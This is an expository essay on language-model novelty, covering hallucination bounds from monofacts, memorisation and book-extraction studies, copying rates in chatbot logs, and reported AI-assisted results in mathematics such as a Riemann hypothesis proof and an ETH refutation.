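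The 59 per cent understates the practical difference, because random errors can take many forms, about twelve per problem in this corpus. A model that has not memorised which error it saw may put half its probability on the correct solution and divide the other half among a dozen wrong ones, at about 4 per cent each, so its top choice is correct by a wide margin. When the errors follow a single false rule, the other half all goes to one wrong solution, and the top choice is close to a coin toss. The pattern had two exceptions. Smaller models did not favour the correct solution in either case, and models did favour it over the results of another single false rule, which corrupted only one step of the working, for reasons that Krestnikov could not explain.

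Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and tested them on a large network of facts with invented names, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge, wrote the training text.

One paper calls the voting effect skill denoising. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time after learning from 100 experts who each had 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors.

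Skill selection can succeed even when most people share a misconception. It depends on people writing more about what they know than about what they don't, as lawyers comment on law more often than other people do. Some of the simulated experts knew only 1 per cent of the facts but wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the models reached almost perfect accuracy. Real text won't always meet this condition, because people with no expertise may write most of the text on a subject where everyone has an opinion.

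In skill generalisation, a model combines facts known to different experts. If one expert knows where a composer was born and another knows who is mayor of that town, neither alone can name the mayor of the composer's birthplace. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guesses based on which names tend to occur together. Its score rose above 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the step reduces the task to selection, since each half of the answer was known to some expert. They also say that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would gain an ability that none of its sources had.

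Another gap in the argument from imitation is that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model predicting the murderer's name in the last chapter has to work it out from the clues.

They reproduced the situation with sequences of eight symbols, using a table that gives the probability of each symbol following another. The training text showed part of the table, followed by a sequence generated from the full table. To predict well, a model had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far. The models learned to do both, although the program that generated the data had the full table and never estimated anything. In a harder version, built on rule 30, the computation needed grew exponentially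 with the amount of hidden information. Imitation can therefore teach a skill that its source never used, but only if the inference takes little enough computation for the model to learn it.

### Facts that occur only once

The remaining argument is that although a model can write things that are not in its data, nearly all of them will be false. It starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species that appear only once in the list. The estimate is that the next sighting has a 5 per cent chance of being a species not yet on the list. Many single sightings suggest that the list is far from complete. Statisticians call the chance of something unseen the missing mass. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out a guarantee that a million independent samples put the estimate within about 0.6 percentage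 points of the true value with 99 per cent confidence.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to language models. In their setting each training document contains at most one fact, all of the documents are true, and a monofact is a fact that occurs in exactly one of them. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, and it estimates the chance that the next document from the same source would contain a fact the model has not seen. With probability at least 1 − δ,

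hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model, writing without a prompt, produces a false statement. A model is calibrated here if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. False statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s, and n is the number of documents. With a million documents and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.006, and the one before it is negligible if false statements outnumber true ones by a billion to one. A monofact rate of 0.2 and a miscalibration of 0.05 then imply that at least about 14 per cent of what the model writes is false.

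If the source has a 20 per cent chance of producing an unseen fact, a calibrated model must assign about 20 per cent of its probability to unseen statements. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of such posts describe something mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

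Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give a short proof, under the same assumptions, that a model that says new things will mostly say false ones even if it is not calibrated. The proof assumes that at most K statements are true, that a much larger number U have not appeared in the data, and that every unseen statement has the same chance q of being true. The expected number of unseen truths is U × q, which cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/U. With 1,000 truths and a billion unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Within this framework the only safe course is to repeat the training data, because a new statement will very probably be false whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or puts it all on one.

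This result depends on the assumption of equal chances, which is that the data give no reason to favour one unseen statement over another, so it does not prove that models cannot discover anything. The assumption is about right for strangers' lunches but wrong for arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala themselves separate arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from rules, and find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts. They also reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it with some loss of calibration. Das and Srivastava add that when people can evaluate a model's output and retrain it on the results, the model may be able to keep innovating with fewer hallucinations.

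### A frontier of plausible candidates

Existing knowledge makes most scientific conjectures plausible but doesn't prove them. A chemist who proposes a new compound, for example, is making an informed guess that can't be derived from the textbooks. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) rebuild the theory around such cases. They divide unseen statements into a small frontier of candidates that the data make plausible but don't settle, and a vast remainder to which the assumption of equal chances still applies. Each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, and counts as a discovery if it is true.

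A model then cannot make discoveries without also hallucinating. For every unit of probability that it places on false frontier candidates, it places an expected α/(1 − α) to β/(1 − β) units on true ones. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, that means between one discovery for every nine falsehoods and three for every seven. In a field with safer conjectures, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is higher, but the discoveries are less surprising.

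The monofact rate enters because it measures how much probability a calibrated model has available for unseen statements. Part of that probability leaks away from the frontier into the hopeless remainder, and ρ stands for the fraction lost. If the sample is large and the remainder contains very few truths, the expected probability of a discovery lies between a floor and a ceiling:

α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − miscalibration) ≤ discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + miscalibration).

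If α = 0.1, β = 0.3, leakage is 0.5, the monofact rate is 0.2 and there is no miscalibration, the ceiling is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. This assumes that all of the model's unseen probability falls on the frontier and that every candidate has the best odds. The floor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. Between 1 and 6 per cent of the model's output should therefore be new and true. A miscalibration of 0.05 would widen the range to 0.75–7.5 per cent.

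Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that monofacts, which the older theory treats as a cause of error, also make discovery possible. If every fact in the data appears many times, the source probably contains few facts that are missing from the data, so a calibrated model will mostly repeat facts from the data.

However, as in the original framework, the theory defines a true statement as one that the source of the documents had some chance of producing. If a model trained on text up to 1911 wrote down general relativity, that would count as a discovery only if the writers of 1911 might have written it too. Otherwise it would count as a hallucination. The ceiling therefore limits how often a model can anticipate the next document from the same source, and does not apply to ideas that the source could not have produced. It is also loose for a model whose developers have accepted worse calibration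 to get more correct answers, since miscalibration raises the ceiling and lowers the floor.

### Monofacts in materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between monofacts and discovery with two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, which have knowledge cut-offs of June and August 2024, respectively. In one task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's geometry that did not name the atoms, and it had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the other task, the model received a sequence of 200 DNA letters and had to name the single edit that would produce given changes in gene activity in three types of human cell. The data for this task were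 published in October 2024, after both models' cut-offs.

The researchers built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained on each example once. The first stage taught the models to answer directly. The second taught them with reasoning that Claude Opus 5 had written for the training examples while able to see the answers. Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both tasks, for both models and after both stages, whether a model had one attempt or sixteen. Letting gpt-oss-20b reason for longer raised its scores on the materials task but didn't change the trend.

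For the materials task, exact pass@16 figures are available for gpt-oss-20b after the second stage. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

| Input to the model | Monofact rate 0 | Monofact rate 0.5 | Monofact rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal geometry | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without crystal geometry | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain is real but modest, and it comes mostly in the upper half of the range. Even with no monofacts, the model found more than a fifth of the formulas, although in theory a calibrated model should discover almost nothing in that case. This may be partly because the experiment defines monofacts differently. In the theory, a monofact is a statement that appears once in the training set. In the experiment, it is a combination of elements that appears once, such as iron and oxygen, so a training set with no monofacts can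 still contain many formulas that occur only once. In the DNA task, a monofact is a sequence that shares no more than 150 letters with any other.

The later test formulas also fall outside the conditions of the theorem, which concerns new samples from the same source as the training data. The mix of elements had changed by September 2025. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the inputs it receives in use. On the later formulas, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's answers were new at every monofact rate, and a higher rate only made more of them correct. A fairer test of the theory uses held-out formulas from the 2024 database. On these, the model produced more new answers as the rate rose, and both discoveries and hallucinations increased, as the theory predicts.

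A high monofact rate usually means a more varied training set, so variety alone might explain the results. To check, Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the monofact rate from 0 to 0.4 while always drawing 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discovery still rose with the rate, which rules out the number of combinations as the cause. But raising the rate also made some combinations more frequent. At a rate of 0, every combination has two examples. At a rate of 0.4, there are 4,000 combinations with one example each and 1,000 with six. The improvement might come from the combinations that the model saw six times, and the control cannot separate their effect from that of the combinations it saw once.

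Repetition weakened the effect, as the theory predicts. When the second stage went over the same examples three or five times instead of once, calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and the upward trend in discovery disappeared. The extra passes helped models trained on few monofacts, but models trained on many did best with a single pass.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether monofacts in one science help with another. They trained models on a fixed set of materials examples combined with DNA examples at different monofact rates. Success on the materials task tended to rise, though unevenly, with the monofact rate of the DNA examples, and at the highest rate it was slightly higher than when models were trained on the materials examples alone. Models trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate made no difference. Rare examples from another field seem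 to help a model that is already learning the field being tested, but they do not give it a general ability to make discoveries.

In all of these results, an answer counts as a discovery only if it matches the recorded formula or edit exactly. This is a common way to test discovery without a laboratory, but it can be too strict, since a model gets no credit for a different material with all the requested properties. It is also generous in one respect, because the question already contains part of the discovery. Someone had to find each material before anyone could describe its geometry and ask for its formula. When the researchers reduced the question to the list of elements, pass@16 at the highest monofact rate fell from 27.8 to 13.9 per cent. A formula can also be new to a database without being new to chemistry, although the test materials were less predictable to both models than the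 training materials before any of this training. To find out whether the unmatched answers include real discoveries, someone would have to make or simulate the proposed materials and measure their properties.

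## How much of what models write is copied

In the materials experiment, researchers could check whether an answer was new against a database of formulas. Prose is harder to check, because a paragraph can repeat its source word for word, in fragments or only in substance. Researchers measure such repetition in several ways, each of which misses something.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
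|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | Give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it writes the rest exactly | Paraphrases, copies with small changes, and stored passages that the prompt does not bring out |
| Overlap of word sequences | Look up every run of two, three or more words from the output in the training corpus | Paraphrases; it also counts stock phrases as copying |
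| Similarity of meaning | Find the training passage closest in meaning to the output | Borrowing spread over several passages, and small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Bits per parameter | Measure how much information about particular training passages the weights hold | Which passages those are, and whether the model would ever write them |

### Word sequences in GPT-2 and earlier models

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) was an early large study of overlap. It tested four models with a set of analyses named RAVEN. Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, GPT-2, was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 passages from outside its training data, and the researchers compared the results with what the human authors had written next. They counted a sequence as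 copied if it occurred anywhere in the training data or earlier in the same text.

Over short stretches the models were less original than people. In the Wikipedia models' output, 2 to 3 per cent of two-word sequences were new, against 6 per cent in the human text. For three-word sequences the figures were 17 to 22 per cent and 31 per cent. Nearly all sequences of more than six words were new, and at that length the models produced more new ones than people did. In one Wikipedia model's output, 83 per cent of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also coined words such as "Swissified", but it occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

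McCoy and colleagues let the models choose only among the 40 most likely next words, which favours familiar pairs and partly explains why short stretches of the output were less novel than human text. When they sampled from the whole vocabulary, the output was more novel than human text at every length but lower in quality, and every other setting that raised novelty also lowered quality.

These percentages do not apply to current models. The corpus for Llama 3.1 is more than a thousand times the size of GPT-2's, so a short phrase is much more likely to occur somewhere in it by chance.

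### Searching a whole corpus for similar meaning

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, looked for similar meaning instead of identical words. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining corpora. They cut each corpus into chunks of up to 512 tokens and turned every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each passage a model wrote, they retrieved the 100 nearest chunks and used a second, more precise program to compare them with the passage token by token. They then divided the best score by the score of a comparable human text from outside the corpus. A ratio below 1 means the model's passage was further from anything in the corpus than the human text was.

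When the models continued Reddit posts and scientific papers, SmolLM's text was about as novel as what the human authors wrote, and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. When the models had no text to continue, their output was closer to their training data, especially in short passages.

Results also varied by task. On school mathematics problems and rewriting tasks, most of the models scored close to the human baseline. A school problem often has only one natural solution, which leaves little room for novelty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most models' answers were further from the corpus than the reference answers. To avoid rewarding nonsense, Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, and only rewrites that overlapped enough with a reference version.

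Davydov and colleagues' most surprising finding is that the instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2 produced more novel text than the base versions in all three domains. Instruction tuning is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They suggest that it encourages more varied explanations as well as a different style.

There are two reasons to be careful with that reading. First, the search covered only the pretraining corpus, so an answer modelled closely on a fine-tuning example would count as novel. Second, some of the extra novelty may be error. In the researchers' own example, the question was what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer was that it passes through the digestive system. The base model's answer was that gum is not harmful, which was much closer to the corpus than the reference answer was. The instruction-tuned model's answer was that gum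 could cause a blockage, which counted as novel and correct even though it departs from the reference answer.

Among the SmolLM2 models, those with 360 million parameters produced more novel text than those with 1.7 billion. Davydov and colleagues think the larger models memorise more, which is plausible because they have more parameters in which to store text.

### How many bits a model can hold

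A training set might include the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that later gives the right answer may have stored it or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the same kind of data. For a passage x, the memorised information in bits is

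max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x)).

Each p is the probability a model gives to the passage. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the model under test needs 40, the model under test has memorised 60 bits about it. If both need 100, it has memorised nothing, however well it predicts the passage. A reference model that can do arithmetic would need few bits to encode the answer to 2¹⁰⁰, so little of a correct answer would count as memorised.

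To find out how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no patterns to generalise from, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorisation. As the researchers added strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

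For a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that gives

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits, and 2.88 × 10¹⁰ ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

If storing ordinary text exactly takes 2 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies, the model could hold about 14 billion tokens, or a thousandth of its corpus, with no capacity left for anything else. The weights therefore cannot contain most of the text word for word.

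The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is an estimate from very small models, and it depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment that used random labels instead of random strings. The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too high or far too low. If a model used all 16 bits of a typical parameter for storage, the 8-billion-parameter model would still have less than 0.01 bits per token.

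This is an average, though, and a model can store some text more fully than other text. Fourteen billion tokens is still as much text as 140,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each.

### What makes a passage likely to come back

According to *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, three things make a model more likely to reproduce a passage. Repetition in the training text has the strongest effect, so a model is much more likely to reproduce a news story that thousands of websites carry than one that appeared once. Larger models reproduce more, and so do models prompted with a longer part of the passage. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training corpus.

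Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text after carefully removing duplicates. As the training set grew, the models completed a smaller share of its passages exactly, until the rate was almost the same as for passages they had never seen. The remaining matches were therefore text that the models could predict without having seen it. Morris and colleagues argue that reproducing a passage does not prove that a model memorised it.

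Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that a suitable comparison can provide the proof. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model, the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from articles written after its training ended. When the target was the next 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages exactly. The same test would also flag up to 1.84 per cent of passages that were not in the training data, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could be ordinary predictability. With a target of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, the rates fell to 0.74 per cent for training passages and 0.04 per cent for the others. An exact match of that length is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unlike a match of only a few words.

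Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia sequences could be extracted exactly from the same model, or 2.57 per cent including near-copies. Both rates are higher than 0.74 per cent because they count any sequence with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, not only those that were the model's top choice.

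### Whole books from open and commercial models

Averages like these hide extreme cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would write exactly the next 50. This test is demanding, because a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 has only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting all 50 right.

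Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract from three models trained on Books3. It gives results for passages that had at least a 1 per cent chance of appearing and for those that had at least a 50 per cent chance.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% chance | Same book, 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 1% chance | Same book, 50% chance |
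|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and it could write out all of the first *Harry Potter* book almost word for word. Yet the researchers could extract only about 0.6 per cent of random Books3 sequences from it. The two results are compatible because, at 2 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take up less than a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model.

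Repetition probably explains the difference between the books, since passages from a famous novel appear on many websites. The two Llama models are close in size, so size alone cannot explain why the later one stored so much more.

Cooper and colleagues also tested the Llama models on four books published after their training. They found no extractable text apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few short parts of one Books3 title, including lines the book quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

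A model can store a passage that it would almost never write. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, compared books from the training data with later books by the same authors. It counted a passage as stored if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the later book's own prose. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had stored 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other stored passages had probabilities around 10⁻²¹, so at a thousand attempts a second, one of them would typically take several times the age of the universe to appear.

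Commercial models have reproduced books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025. According to Rijo, the researchers recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and about 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. The Decoder reports that they counted only blocks of at least 100 words, the longest of which had 9,070. They tried 13 books, and many yielded less than 10 per cent, according to PPC Land. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures show what such systems can store but not how current ones behave.

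*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) does not support its broad claim that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that this figure counts any run of five matching words, such as "two cups on the table", and pools 100 outputs for every excerpt. Each prompt also included a detailed summary of the passage, so a model could produce some matches by rearranging the summary. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent although no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its own excerpt. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does report some real copying, with unbroken passages of hundreds of words, but it did not test books that the models could not have seen. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of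 the 85 to 90 per cent is memorised.

### Copying in ordinary conversations

People trying to recover a book get far more copied text than people using a chatbot for other things. Lawsuits by news organisations against OpenAI and Microsoft have produced some figures on everyday use. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction, or 0.00012 per cent, Rijo reports. The plaintiffs' experts found a similar rate for the *New York Times*. Microsoft found that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant, or 0.7 per cent, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. That rate is thousands of times higher than OpenAI's, but it comes from a different product and a looser test. A 16-word match can also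 be a quotation that many outlets carried, or text from an article that the software has just retrieved from the web.

These counts cover only the works in dispute, which most people do not ask a chatbot about, so they are weak evidence of how much of a typical answer comes from somewhere in the training corpus. OpenAI has also added a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Conversations since then therefore contain less copied text than the model would have produced without the filter.

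### New wording and new ideas

The evidence on wording shows that models don't mostly paste together long pieces of other people's text, but it doesn't settle whether they reuse other people's ideas. A translated proof, for example, shares almost no words with the original but contains no new mathematics. McCoy and colleagues also looked at quality, because random words would score very well on novelty. They say their main tests concern the form of language, not its meaning.

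Text that overlaps heavily with earlier writing can also contain new ideas. "The conjecture is false" differs by one word from a sentence that mathematicians may have written many times, but it could report an important discovery. A search for similar meaning would probably also match the two sentences, because they are about the same thing.

Low similarity in meaning is better evidence against copying than new wording is, because it makes a paraphrase of any single passage unlikely. The model may still have combined several passages or invented something false. The measure also compares outputs only with the corpus, not with each other. A model could write the same new sentence every time, so the higher novelty after instruction tuning is compatible with a loss of variety after preference training.

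To show that an idea is new, someone has to identify the claim in the text, look for earlier versions of it in any wording, and check that it is true. The searchable training data that Mossel requests would help people find earlier versions, but an automatic similarity score cannot replace a reader who understands the claim.

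## What AI results in mathematics and science show

Mathematics is the easiest field to check new claims in, and systems built around language models made some of their first accepted discoveries there. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write short programs, scored each one automatically and put the best back into the prompt. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, 16 more than the previous record. In 2025 its successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Both systems relied on a program that could score partial progress, which suits a search for better objects but not most proofs. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still asked why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection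 that led to a discovery. That July several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, Olympiad problems have known answers.

### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), published four days later, gives these figures.

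| Measure | Number | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 | – |
| Problems fully solved | About 234 | 63% |
| Problems solved in special cases | About 100 | 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 1% |
| Other proofs that needed repairs | 14 | 4% |

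Of the 372 results, 294 were not counterexamples. This matters because a single example can disprove a general statement, so a machine might succeed without much insight by trying far more candidates than a person could. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found a similar pattern among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on that list, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

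The model also did not need an enormous search for each problem. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem it published results on.

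One of the larger results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because the natural approach required a formula of a particular simple type to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model settled the question in 62 pages without using such a formula.

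### A strip without zeros

Another result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and study its zeros, the values of s at which it equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from the well-understood trivial zeros, they all lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros in this strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

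Before October 2026, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that lies along the edge of the critical strip and narrows as the imaginary part grows. Nobody had excluded them from a strip of constant width, however thin. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Zeros in the critical strip are symmetric about its centre line, so none of them has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out a quarter of the strip.

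The result also limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the difference is at most x^(7/8), whereas the Riemann hypothesis implies a limit of x^(1/2). For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. The model's theorem limits the error in the predicted count to roughly 10⁷⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁴⁰.

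Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after striking out multiples of other numbers. According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to get this result, so it probably used much more than three hours of computing.

Mathematicians disagree about how original the proof is. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much" and another from the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it "a very strong intermediate result" and said that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

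These judgements can be reconciled, since the first is about the ingredients and the other two are about the conclusion. On the grades of novelty set out earlier, the theorem is an undrawn consequence, even if much of its proof is recombination. Making the two methods compatible can't have been an obvious step, even if it sounds small in hindsight, because both methods were in print and the prize for joining them was large.

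### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a wider family of functions.

The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov gave for an easier version of the problem. In that version, polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers, and the task becomes one of bounding how many solutions an equation has. Stepanov's idea was to build an auxiliary polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has at most as many zeros as its degree, counting repeats. If it has degree D and vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then

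m × N ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m.

For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a stronger bound.

Stepanov's method uses derivatives to check that a polynomial vanishes several times at a point. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method has no obvious counterpart for the original Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge explains that the new proof imitates this repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, which means a million lifts when X = 10¹².

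Alpöge chose the direction. He had the idea of combining two quite different arguments that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and the √X suggestion was one of tens of steps that amazed him. This is one participant's account, and he works for Anthropic. The conversations with Claude would show more exactly who proposed what, but by his account the model contributed central steps of the proof as well as routine calculation.

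Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that the code proves the right theorem. They compared its statement of the hypothesis with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Rubinstein adds in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

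The proof uses a great deal of existing mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that it appears to need the full strength of modern work on the Langlands programme, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

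Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, the unexpected move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The closest thing to such a move so far is the chain of √X lifts. The idea could count as a new concept, the highest of the grades, if number theorists find that chains of lifts can replace multiplicity in other problems, but it is too early to tell.

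### An algorithm found without human input

The clearest evidence about what a model can do alone comes from computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods had been found, but with each of them, every added switch still multiplied the work by some fixed factor. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a constant δ above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest inputs.

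The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time eventually falls below 2^(δn) for every such δ. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A model at OpenAI found a refutation on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Both papers give the running time as

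2^O(n log log n / √log n).

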